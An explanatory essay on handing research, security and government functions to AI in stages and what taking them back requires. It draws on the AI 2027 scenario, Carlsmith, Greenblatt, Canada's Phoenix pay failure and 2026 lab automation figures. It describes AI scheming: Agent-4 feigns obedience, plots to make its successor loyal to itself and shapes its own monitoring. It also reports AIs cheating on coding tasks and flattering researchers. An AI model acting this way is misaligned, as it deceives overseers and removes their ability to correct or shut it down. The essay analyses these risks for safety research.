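# Which functions to hand to AI first: research, security or government, and which can be taken back

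## What a staged handoff is and what taking a function back requires

A staged handoff transfers important functions to AI systems one after another, with a chance to stop or reverse between steps. Researchers and companies that plan for more advanced AI have proposed several versions, and they disagree about the order. Which function should go first has to be considered together with which functions humans could later take back. People go in stages so that they can learn from one step before taking the next, and what they learn is of little use if they can no longer go back.

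The order also matters because a change in one field alters the others. *Cyborg periods*, an essay about AI transforming different fields at different times, gives the example of AI systems that are very good at persuasion, which would also change research by making some lines of inquiry unpopular and shifting people's attention.

The functions in dispute fall into three groups, and one of them is research. A laboratory hands over a small part of its research when it lets an AI system choose the next day's experiments. An AI developer does the same when its current model helps design the next, more capable one (a successor model). This group includes alignment research, the work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend.

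Another group of functions is security and enforcement, which ranges from bank software that blocks a card when a purchase looks like fraud to police forces and armies. Defensive security protects one's own systems, whereas enforcement powers are the ability to make others comply, by armed force, arrest, seizure or disabling their systems. In plans, the word "security" sometimes refers to one of these and sometimes to both.

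Administration and government cover the rest, from the town office that issues parking permits to the cabinet that sets tax policy. Payroll belongs here.

### Letting AI decide and having to trust it

Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) distinguishes two ways of handing a function to AI in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a March post for the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. In a decision handoff, AI systems actually make the decisions, even if a human still formally approves them. In a trust handoff, AI systems could seriously harm or overpower the people who rely on them, and those people trust them not to.

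Kokotajlo's small example of a decision handoff is a programmer who gives Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a general goal and then accepts each suggestion with a keystroke unless he can see within two seconds that it is absurd. The large example comes from AI 2027, the group's earlier fictional scenario, in which an army of superintelligent systems officially answers to a human Oversight Committee by July 2028. The systems negotiate and carry out a complex treaty with their Chinese counterpart, and the committee doesn't object. Each time it had objected before, the AI patiently explained and the committee conceded that it had been wrong.

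The post's analogy is a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but he will approve whatever the vizier advises, so anyone trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or ban the new religion should study the vizier's thinking. One commenter pointed to a disguised version, in which a president makes every decision personally but works from briefings that an AI wrote. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes the same point about laboratories, where whoever controls which hypotheses and evidence come up for discussion can shape a decision without the right to approve it.

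The small example of trust is again a programmer, who has let Claude write most of a codebase. Anthropic's security tests indicate that the model could have planted vulnerabilities without the programmer noticing. It probably did not, and the programmer carries on. The large example is Agent-4, the AI system at the centre of AI 2027 in September 2027. Thousands of copies of it run across the data centres of a fictional company, OpenBrain. Agent-4 already works in all three groups of functions: it has helped to build its own network security, it advises the company's leaders on strategy, and its new task is to design and align its successor. If it is only pretending to obey, OpenBrain has lost control of its own systems, and Agent-4 and its descendants quite plausibly end up controlling the whole world.

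Kokotajlo expects the handoff of trust to come before the handoff of decisions, possibly long before. In the darker of AI 2027's two endings, the point of no return comes around September 2027, yet executives and politicians go on arguing and issuing orders for months afterwards. The AIs obey because their plan depends on looking obedient. Researchers call this scheming, which means that an AI pretends to be aligned while pursuing its own aims. In principle, the reverse could happen, with AIs making every important decision under controls so good that they could not seize power if they tried, but Kokotajlo finds this hard to imagine.

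A second analogy in the post, about a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive, is more relevant to taking functions back. A bad decision handoff is like hiring someone who is honest and follows every instruction, but who has a different appetite for risk and leads the organisation somewhere the board never wanted to go. The board can still fire that person. A bad trust handoff is like hiring someone who lies and gets rivals thrown off the board. When the remaining members try to fire this chief executive, they cannot, and the outcome depends on the goodwill of the person they want to remove.

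A commenter on the post called both concepts "slippery" and hard to falsify. Kokotajlo had suggested that humanity might avoid trust handoff forever by having AIs watch one another, but had also described diverse AIs monitoring one another as the mild end of trust handoff. The commenter added that the employees of any company could wreck it if they all decided to, yet nobody describes shareholders as having "handed off trust" to the working class. Without a line between the two conditions, no one can show that a forecast of trust handoff by some date was wrong. People can also slide from a safe claim (the AIs in any automated economy could take over if they all colluded) to a bold one (a very risky handoff is inevitable) without noticing.

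Kokotajlo replied that the concepts are falsifiable, though he would welcome easier ways to measure them. He admitted that the comparison with employees left him dissatisfied with his own proposal, and he asked for better terms. The reader suggested asking how much oversight exists, how well people have designed the checks, and whether one AI or many competing AIs hold power. The reader has the stronger argument about dating the handoffs, because the post itself describes both kinds as spectra, which have no single date. The distinction is still useful for describing what has gone wrong when humans lose control of a function.

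### What a firm needs to take back its payroll

Taking a function back means that humans, or a system they choose, actually resume the work. This requires noticing the fault, having the authority to withdraw the function, having the means to compel withdrawal, and being able to do the work without the AI. Each of these can be checked for a particular function, even though it may be impossible to settle whether trust passed to AI in a given month.

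Suppose a firm with 300 employees lets an AI system run its payroll. The system reads the timesheets, works out the tax and sends the money. If it underpays someone, the fault is easy to notice on payday. A fault is much harder to notice if the system pays slightly too little into a pension that nobody will examine for twenty years, so the firm needs some record other than the AI's own reports.

The finance director can end the arrangement, but a director who signs off 300 payslips in a minute has authority in name only. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of ways AI could cause catastrophe, lists what a reviewer needs: adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse or stop an action.

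In this case, the firm can compel withdrawal by calling the bank to cancel the system's access to the firm's account. Payroll software cannot prevent the call. The firm would be less able to compel withdrawal if it had also let the same AI manage its passwords and its dealings with the bank.

Somebody also has to be able to do the work on the morning after the phone call, which means knowing how to calculate 300 people's pay and having the records in a form that a person can read.

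The Canadian government failed on that last point with ordinary software, not AI. In 2016 it moved the pay of 290,000 employees to a new system called Phoenix. To save money, it had already eliminated about 1,200 pay adviser positions in 46 departments and agencies and replaced them with 460 advisers at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The responsible department also took four months to recognise that it had a serious problem and about a year more to understand it better, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). Unprocessed pay requests at the centre rose from 95,600 at the launch to 494,500 in June 2017.

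The government had the authority to withdraw Phoenix, and a pay program cannot resist being withdrawn, but the government had nothing to return to. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Government Operations and Estimates* records that the opposition member Erin Weir asked why the old system, which had run alongside Phoenix from February to April 2016, could not have continued for a few more months. Judy Foote, the minister responsible, answered that she had been told there was "no going back". One reason was that the government had let pay advisers go or moved them into other jobs.

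The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes a consultants' report, delivered two weeks before the launch, that recommended running the old and new systems in parallel in case anything went wrong. The executives in charge of Phoenix did not consider the consultants' findings before they went ahead. Their contingency plan had several scenarios, and in all but one of them Phoenix would keep operating while staff fixed the problem.

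The other 55 departments and agencies offer a rough comparison, because they used the same software but kept about 800 pay advisers of their own. In a November 2016 statement on openparliament.ca (2016), Foote said they were not having the same difficulty. The evidence for this is thin, because the Auditor General had no count of unprocessed requests for those departments and found that the share of employees with pay errors had risen across all departments and agencies. Experienced staff did not prevent errors in Phoenix, but they plausibly corrected more of them.

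Canada lost its pay advisers through layoffs, which are visible, but skill can also fade while everyone keeps their job. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, an essay on what might follow if AIs took over civilisation's important decisions, argues that the AIs might choose to give those decisions back, and that people should therefore not dismantle their own decision-making institutions. Nobody would then have to force the AIs to give up control, but humans would still need to be able to do the work. A commenter replied that keeping the institutions is not enough. People who only review an AI's proposals get no practice in producing their own, and their reviews can sound competent long after they have lost the ability. Good performance by the AI makes this worse, because no failure exposes the loss and spare human capacity starts to look like waste.

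The European Union's AI Act covers part of the list. Its rules for high-risk systems, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, require that the people overseeing a system can detect anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state. This covers noticing, authority and, if the software's stop control works, the means. Article 14 does not require that anyone remain able to do the job after the system has halted. The rules also do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) moves their start for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

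### Stopping a system and undoing its work

People use "reversible" to mean two different things. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix humans and AI, calls a delegation reversible if the team can give the task back to a person "without friction or stigma". It requires this because organisations under pressure to produce keep delegating more. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the word for how far a task's effects can be undone. It counts a financial trade, a deleted database and an email to an outsider as irreversible, but not a draft of the same email.

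Taking a function back can be easy when undoing the AI's work is hard, and the reverse is also true. A firm can move its payroll from an AI to a clerk tomorrow and still spend years recovering overpayments. An office that can delete an AI's draft in a second may have nobody left who could write a better one.

Phoenix shows that undoing a handoff can take years. The Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government's new pay system* reports a backlog of more than 233,000 pay transactions in September 2025, 7% of them over six years old. The audit warns that existing errors may carry over into Dayforce, the replacement the government is preparing, if staff do not clear the backlog first. The Canadian Press' *Phoenix Pay Errors Continue to Haunt Public Service a Decade After Launch* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the government was still pursuing Karine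 Chawla, a transport department employee, for $35,000 in overpayments dating back to 2017, a claim that switching Phoenix off would not settle.

The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more faulty results the system produces and the more there is to undo. With pay, someone can at least recalculate the amounts. With research, the results may include a successor model that other people are already using, and with enforcement, they may include a death.

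### Which orders people defend

Proposals differ on which function to hand over first, and some reject the idea of a sequence. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* starts with research. It discusses deferring to AIs, which means leaving them nearly all the work of building more capable and aligned successor models, along with managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. This would begin once AIs are slightly more capable than safety research, its implementation and strategy require. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040, also starts with research. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, its roadmap would hand over to AIs just capable enough to automate AI research and safety work, once developers have ensured that they are aligned. In practice, security is moving early.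 OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it expects models soon to drive most of its security work, including defence against other models. The closest to a worked-out case for starting with administration is *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo 2025), which would give AIs limited tasks in governing AI, subject to review, much as legislatures delegate to expert agencies. In contrast to these sequences, one of the ideal outcomes that Kokotajlo describes is to hand over trust and decisions together, and only after people have a high degree of assurance that it is a good idea. Some would never hand over force, arguing that whoever holds it can refuse to return anything else. Caputo takes a weaker position, suggesting that the rules for autonomous military AI may have to come from humans, or from AIs under close human instruction. Refusing to hand over force is compatible with any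 of the sequences.

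## Research first: plans to let AIs do alignment research and design their successors

Plans that start with research respond to the worry that humans alone may be too slow to work out how to make very capable AI safe. In 2022 Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, proposed aiming first for an AI system good enough to take over alignment research and help with the rest of the work toward a safe superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task). He called this smaller goal an alignment MVP, after the software industry's "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product worth releasing. OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023, when it set up a team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. The company dissolved the team within a year, but the goal still appeared in the safety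 plans of several laboratories.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed the idea in two essays from 2025. He defines an alignment MVP as an AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, one in which humans design it by themselves and one in which they first build an alignment MVP and then finish the job with its help. Anyone who could complete the humans-only route could also build the MVP, because a weaker system should be no harder to align than a superintelligence. People might also manage to build the MVP even if they could get no further on their own. Carlsmith expects the MVP to be much easier to build, but this is open to dispute, because building it first saves little if nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the first trustworthy automated researcher.

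### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith bases his case for urgency on two feedback loops. In the capability loop, developers use AIs to help build more capable AIs, which then do the same research better and faster. In the safety loop, developers have AIs they can already use safely work on making more capable ones safe, then use those for the next round of safety work. People contribute to both loops, but their number and speed hardly change from one generation of models to the next.

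If AIs speed up only the capability loop, alignment researchers will run short of time. Suppose AIs let a company do a year of capability research in a month, but its alignment researchers get no comparable help. They then have a month for problems that would once have had a year, and the next round may be shorter still. Carlsmith thinks either the safety loop can keep pace or people can hold the capability loop back. AIs can help with holding it back too, for instance by assessing risks or monitoring an agreement to slow down. He doubts that companies and governments will hold back for very long, so he gives automated alignment research a lot of weight. Someone who expects a long global pause has less reason to accept the plan.

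He thinks the best time for this work is when AIs are capable enough to improve safety a great deal but could not yet disempower humanity, given the precautions around them. He calls this period a "sweet spot" and suggests that developers who can slow down only briefly may do best to slow down then. A "spicy zone" follows, in which AIs could take over and people rely on them choosing not to. This zone is very close to Kokotajlo's trust handoff.

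A company in the sweet spot could still force its AIs to give research back. But Carlsmith admits that the sweet spot may not exist, because AIs may become dangerous before they become useful. Developers may also pass through it too quickly to benefit, or fail to get good safety work out of AIs that are capable of it. He also concedes that people have reason to distrust a developer who rushes toward dangerous AI and promises to stop at the last moment.

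The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, reject the plan altogether, as Carlsmith understands them. They think AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until alignment has advanced radically, and that unenhanced humans cannot make that advance either. On this view, the world would have to pause AI development until it found ways to enhance human researchers.

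### Why Carlsmith starts with experiments

A job is easier to automate when someone can tell whether it has gone well. Carlsmith therefore sorts research by how people judge it. The easiest research to judge has a number to improve, such as a model's error in predicting text, and capability research has many such numbers. Physics and biology usually lack a single score, but experts tend to reach agreement because they can run another experiment or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and speculation about the long-term future, people can only think and argue, and they often keep disagreeing.

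Much alignment research is experimental work, such as measuring how often a model deceives its users or studying what happens inside it. Some is conceptual, such as judging which dangers matter most or whether a strategy for building a superintelligence is sound. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first, then use large numbers of automated researchers to test ways of checking work that humans struggle to assess. Those methods would help people automate the conceptual work.

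People can judge a piece of work by examining it or by examining whoever produced it. A reader who wants to know if a string theory textbook is accurate can work through the equations or look into the professors who wrote it. To examine AI research directly, people can divide a difficult result into smaller pieces or have AIs criticise one another's work. Carlsmith doubts that this is always enough. A large team of untrained online workers could not assess new work in string theory even if someone split it into small tasks, and physicists might be just as unable to assess superhuman physics. Examining the producer means studying how an AI behaves on work that humans can check, and whether it behaves the same way on work they cannot check.

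Humans can stay involved after an alignment MVP is built. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the point at which they no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. Before then, automated research could run without waiting for humans, who would read the results and step in when they found a problem. This makes research much easier to take back, because people are constantly looking for faults and some of them still understand the work.

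Scheming makes all of this harder, since a scheming AI could sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. In 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that that year's models were scheming. He also argued that alignment research may not need AIs with long-term goals of their own, because developers can give each system a short and limited task. If the AIs turned out to be scheming, he would first look for another plan. He also lists the option of using them anyway, but only for research that people can check very thoroughly, and he calls this very dangerous.

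### What Greenblatt would hand over

Carlsmith's essays mostly stop before the point where humans are no longer involved. Ryan Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, starts at that point. He mainly considers a developer in a hurry, though he says that deferring to AIs in a rush carries huge risks and that having more time would be far better.

Besides building successor models, the AIs would deal with outside dangers that grow while a developer or state waits, such as a rival's misaligned AI, a hostile government or terrorists with a biological weapon. They would also make strategic decisions, such as when to make AIs more capable and when to hold off. Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies, each working at perhaps 50 times human speed for months, so that the project would run for the equivalent of a decade or two of human working time.

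Humans would keep the long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with the resources of space. To protect those decisions, the AIs would have to remain corrigible, which means that they obey a designated group of people, are honest with them, let them change the AIs' instructions, and neither manipulate nor obstruct them. The AIs would also gather influence and resources to hand back to humans. So Greenblatt intends the handover to be temporary, at least for values. The weak point is that the people in charge, much like Kokotajlo's child king, would depend on the AIs for their understanding of a world that was changing very fast.

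Greenblatt expects deference to arrive task by task. A company might let AIs work unchecked on some problems while still checking or restricting them on others. If the AIs were reliable at everything except strategy, humans could keep making the strategic choices until a later model was good enough. He would move to full deference once the AIs were clearly good at making further deference go well, because by then waiting for humans could put the developer at a serious disadvantage.

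### The "Basin of Good Deference"

Greenblatt doesn't expect the first AIs in this position to be perfect, but he hopes they will be good enough to improve themselves, with each generation building a successor that is better aligned, wiser and more competent at managing the situation. He calls this condition the Basin of Good Deference. Similarly, a ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls towards the bottom, but one released outside the rim rolls away.

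A toy calculation shows how much depends on whether the first AIs are aligned well enough to design successors with fewer faults than their own. If each generation has 80% as many faults as the one before, about a tenth of the original number remain after ten generations, whereas at 120% the number grows about sixfold. Nobody knows the real figure, and alignment may not reduce to a single number.

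Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but he does not know how it works or how hard it is to enter. If there is no such basin, people could still defer to AIs on other tasks, but not on making deference itself go well. They would then need to aim for something else, such as a pause of several decades in which humans do the alignment research.

Even inside the basin, safety work takes time and computing power. The extra effort might be negligible or ten times the effort that goes into capabilities. In practice, this work uses up lead time, which is how long the leading developer can slow down before a rival catches up. The AIs could add to the lead time by sharing safety methods, negotiating agreements or sabotaging foreign rivals. A state might instead use its lead to seek military advantage.

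### Why the AIs should be barely capable enough

Greenblatt wants the AIs to be only just capable enough because he expects more capable models to be more likely to scheme and harder to oversee on any given task. Weaker models would also have more trouble taking over if they did scheme. He suggests aiming for AIs that match the best human experts in safety research and judgement without being qualitatively smarter.

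Greenblatt mostly dismisses the idea that a smarter AI's speed would justify the risk. Humans would need at least a few months to prepare a safe handover, so it matters little whether the AIs then run at 20 or 500 times human speed. The initial AIs can also decide later whether to hand over to a smarter model, and they will have more working time than humans to consider this.

He worries that companies will do the opposite. Handing over to an AI sounds more frightening than training a more powerful one, so a company may keep scaling up its models and put off working out how to defer to them safely. Even AIs "barely capable" of taking over the research may already be extremely superhuman in some other respect, or may become so within weeks, and he has no solution to this problem.

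Greenblatt writes in the post that, given a good start, he thinks the AIs have a pretty high chance (">90%?") of managing the risks with a small or moderate amount of lead time, such as a month. The good start matters more than the exact figure, because for most of the post he assumes that someone else has dealt with scheming, yet he thinks scheming makes up most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months of lead time. If a developer had only a 50% chance of a good start, a 90% chance of success afterwards would give a 45% chance overall, plus any chance of succeeding by luck after a bad start.

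### The arithmetic of an early handoff

One sympathetic reader of Greenblatt has put numbers on the argument for handing over to AI early. The numbers are guesses, but they show what the argument depends on.

Suppose a careful company is ahead, but a reckless rival is three months from a runaway process in which AIs improve AI software faster and faster. To protect the world from the results, the careful company needs powerful AIs of its own. Building them safely may take 25 to 125 years of progress in machine learning, philosophy and related fields at the current human pace, so finishing in three months would require working 100 to 500 times faster.

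AIs might manage to do this research. They could think 50 times as fast as people, going from 1,000 human researchers to 100,000 AI ones might multiply output by another 10 to 20, and working around the clock would triple it. The combined speedup is between 1,500 and 3,000 times, which leaves a lot of room for wasted effort.

Close human checking uses up far more than that room. People who check conceptual research properly have to read it, learn the new techniques and develop a feel for the subject, which is about as much work as doing the research. With good oversight tools, research might still go ten times faster, so three months would produce two and a half years of progress. That is a tenth of the lowest estimate of what the company needs. On these numbers, a company that insists on checking everything will not be ready for the rival.

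If humans cannot check the work, little would stop a scheming AI, so the company should choose AIs that are unlikely to scheme. This again favors weaker models, which also take less time to train and so leave more of the company's lead for testing and for the work. If the company waits too long to hand over the work, its AIs may no longer have time to finish it, so it trains more capable ones, which uses up still more of the lead.

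This calculation looks optimistic about how much research AIs could do, compared with *AI 2027*. In that scenario, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast, speed up algorithmic progress only about fiftyfold, because they have to wait for computing power to run experiments. At that rate, three months would produce twelve and a half years of progress, half of the lowest estimate. The argument for early handoff therefore holds only if the missing research consists mostly of thinking rather than running experiments. Greenblatt does expect work on improving deference to benefit more from extra labour, relative to computing power, than capability research does.

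There are several conditions under which the argument fails:

- The leading company may not be careful. If it would race ahead regardless, handing over early buys no safety.
- Time may help in ways the calculation leaves out. The rival could stumble or governments could reach an agreement, and a disaster in the first month would destroy those chances.
- The company's leaders, or the government, might use the AIs to seize power. Oversight offers little protection against people who can change the safeguards.
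- Larger models may scheme less. If they learn from fewer examples, developers can prepare those examples with more care.

The risk that a rival steals the AI, however, favours an early handover, because a stolen model that is very good at AI research would shorten the lead over that rival more than a weaker one would.

A related proposal is to train AIs specifically in conceptual reasoning, so that they are ready for the work at a lower level of general ability. Companies have little commercial reason to do this, so outsiders could contribute. But the same training could make an AI better at reasoning about its own goals and noticing where they differ from its developer's. If companies hand over the work on a fixed date regardless of what their AIs can do, or never hand it over, the training may do more harm than good.

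### When research can no longer go back

The main objection to starting with research is that people may not be able to take it back. The best-known illustration is the AI Futures Project's scenario, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. They thought the events it describes for 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. A story like this is evidence only of what informed people find plausible.

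In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is running hundreds of thousands of copies of a model called Agent-3 in June 2027. Removing the human researchers would slow the research by only half. Agent-3 then helps to align its successor, Agent-4, and fails for the same reasons as OpenBrain's staff, not because it is scheming. The staff cannot tell well enough whether their methods have worked, and their managers are unwilling to give up performance for safety. Training mostly rewards Agent-4 for completing difficult tasks and can punish only the dishonesty that someone can detect. Agent-4 develops aims of its own and plans to make the next model, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

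A hidden fault in one model can shape the next without any ill intent at the start. Once Agent-5 is running, switching off Agent-4 would leave the fault in place. OpenBrain has no independent record of what Agent-5's aims should have looked like from the inside.

In September 2027, where Kokotajlo places the point of no return, OpenBrain still has much of what it needs to take research back. Monitoring has found several pieces of indirect evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company, and staff have written a memo about it. A joint committee of company and government representatives has the authority to stop. The company and the government have also agreed on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. The safety team suggests replacing Agent-4 with Agent-3, which would then design a more transparent successor.

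The committee votes 6–4 to carry on. The evidence is inconclusive, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. By November, Agent-5 is in use and has designed much of the system meant to monitor it. The story says humans could probably still switch it off even then, and describes December as probably the last month when they had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

The September date is therefore better read as a judgement about what the people in charge would do than about what they could do. The scenario's other ending supports this reading. OpenBrain starts with the same AI and the same powers over it in both endings, but in this one it learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, as AI Futures Project recalls in a later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026).

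The story is also not a test of handing over research alone, because OpenBrain put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity as well. It did so because the model was a superhuman hacker and Chinese spies were a serious threat, but this made Agent-4 harder to force out. A company that handed over research but kept its network security separate would be better able to remove the AI, though it would still face the problem of faults in the successor. In this respect the scenario challenges the view that handing over enforcement is the step people cannot reverse, because Agent-4 has no army or police force in September 2027.

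### Research that nobody has time to check

The scenario depends on OpenBrain being unable to tell good alignment research from bad. Greenblatt thinks this is a real difficulty even if no AI is scheming. He suggests that a developer could test its AIs with a long trial before deferring to them. If the AIs were going to work for five months afterwards, the trial might last one month, which at 50 times human speed would produce about four years' worth of research. But in some fields people take many months or years to judge that much research, and the developer would be running the trial because it was short of time.

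Humans have produced impressive but doubtful alignment research without help from AI. A few years ago, many researchers took up interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. They could often explain 40–60% of some behaviour and show interesting results, but the safety questions may depend on the last few per cent. Other researchers eventually objected, but an automated laboratory could produce years' worth of such work before anyone had read enough of it to object.

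Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, argues that automation favours capability research over alignment research. Carlsmith's way of sorting research gives one reason to agree, since capability researchers more often have a metric to improve. Some theoretical alignment problems also have to be solved one after another, so adding thousands of AI workers speeds them up less than it speeds up experiments that can run side by side. Commercial pressure also favours capability research. Greenblatt notes that companies will want AIs that work well on tasks with quick, visible results, but have no comparable short-term reason to get rid of scheming, because a scheming AI that is waiting to act looks at least as good as an honest one.

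If Lermen is right, handing over "research" as a single function would speed up both of Carlsmith's loops and widen the gap between them. A company could still spend its AI labour on alignment, but it would lose speed relative to its competitors. It also might not take the AIs' advice. Greenblatt imagines leaders who would prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of AI takeover, to a 20% chance of building it with no takeover risk.

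### Replies to the objection

Carlsmith answers that capability research has trouble with evaluation too. AIs already cheat on coding tasks and tell researchers what they want to hear, which slows down companies trying to automate their own work. These companies also hope to automate biology and other sciences where success is hard to score, so they have strong reasons to solve the problem. This reply is good for experimental alignment research but weaker for conceptual work. Carlsmith also worries that the solutions may come too late, after the capability loop has used up most of the available time.

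Others point out that alignment researchers disagree about almost everything, which makes it hard to say what an AI should learn from them. Greenblatt replies that a plan that relied on human researchers would have the same problem. He thinks it would probably be good enough for AIs to match the judgement of any one of several well-known researchers, even though those researchers disagree strongly with one another. Poor judgement within that range might make progress several times slower, but he does not expect it to be ruinous.

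Greenblatt says less about taking research back. He wants some process that keeps checking how deference is going, and he wants the AIs themselves to stop and bring humans back in if that seems better. But if the AIs outperform humans at this work and no one can slow down, he thinks that letting them fix whatever is going wrong would be better than halting. He says that recovering after deferring to schemers "isn't really a promising hope". His plan depends on getting the first AIs right, with partial deference and testing beforehand to improve the odds.

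Carlsmith's version is much easier to reverse, because people keep reading the research and can still follow it. The objection in the early-handoff argument is that this reading takes time the developer may not have. So whether the leading developer can hand over research first and still take it back depends heavily on how long it can wait. It also depends on whether the developer has kept an older model it trusts and people who can work with that model, as OpenBrain had with Agent-3.

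The AI Futures Project's later scenario leaves OpenBrain less time to pause, because two strong competitors are each only a month behind. A committee that would not give up a two-month lead to investigate Agent-4 would presumably find it even harder to stop with a one-month lead. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's own proposal, AI 2040, would create more time by slowing research, requiring more openness from laboratories and spreading power across more companies and countries.

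## Research already handed over: the AI laboratories in 2026

Carlsmith and Greenblatt discuss handing research to AI as a step that a developer would prepare for and then take. The leading laboratories have already begun handing it over, one task at a time, and some publish figures on their progress. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted or delayed part of this work for periods ranging from eleven days to at least six weeks. Those pauses are the closest thing so far to a test of whether a laboratory can take research back.

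### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that laboratories publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and what they use their computing power for.

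Anthropic's own models rated the work, so the estimate depends on how well Claude can judge its own work. If the models overrate their contribution by the same amount every month, the estimate is too high, but the steep rise is still real. The estimate also measures AI's share of the work, which can differ from its share of the progress, because an AI could lead a quarter of the projects without leading any of the important ones.

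Claude's share of the code is much larger, at more than 90% in September, according to Anthropic's October securities filing. The company also said in the filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024 (Infobae, 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). The gap between 90% and 26% is plausible, because an engineer can decide what to build and have Claude write all the code.

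OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was below the humans'. This count includes hours in which agents make no progress, so the success rates are more useful. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI calls this level of ability an automated "research intern" and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

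Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, and attributed the unusually strong score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains in an interview published on 29 November and covered by The News International.

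Both statements can be true. If each advance in AI takes more work than the last, a laboratory might need more and more AI help just to keep improving at its old rate. It could then depend heavily on AI even though its progress was steady, and that dependence is what matters for taking research back.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is less acceleration than its code figures might suggest. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement far lower, at researchers working about five times as fast. If Redwood is right, a company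 could be close to doubling its pace while believing it was still far from doing so.

Outsiders have had one close look, when METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent staff into Anthropic with access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The public cannot check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic saw that evidence and remained quite uncertain how to interpret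 it. Taking research back first requires noticing that something is wrong, and for that the public mostly has to rely on people inside the company, who are themselves unsure.

### Choosing the next experiment

People can steer research as long as they choose the experiments, even if AI does everything else. Choosing experiments takes judgement, and many researchers expected AI to take over that work later than coding.

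In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions for eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran the experiments every time, so a model could not win just by writing better code. They compared the results with the best attempt at each task by 24 human experts. Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts, and models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models would have matched the best expert attempts less than four months before they reached 2.3 times that efficiency.

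Eight tasks are a small sample of AI research, but the comparison was hard for the model, which had to beat the best of several people rather than the average. The result also matters commercially, because computing power is one of the main limits on how fast a laboratory can work.

In an internal experiment, Anthropic took difficult points from real research sessions and tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than the human researcher had. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

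Alignment research has been harder for models to judge. Anthropic built the AI Safety Taste Evaluation (TASTE) from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers rated them. At first, the researchers' preferences predicted those of their colleagues only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Anthropic then had the raters discuss their scores and kept the pairs they felt confident about. It estimates that human researchers agree with the final answers 77% of the time. The best model in the test, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time when it reasoned at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly.

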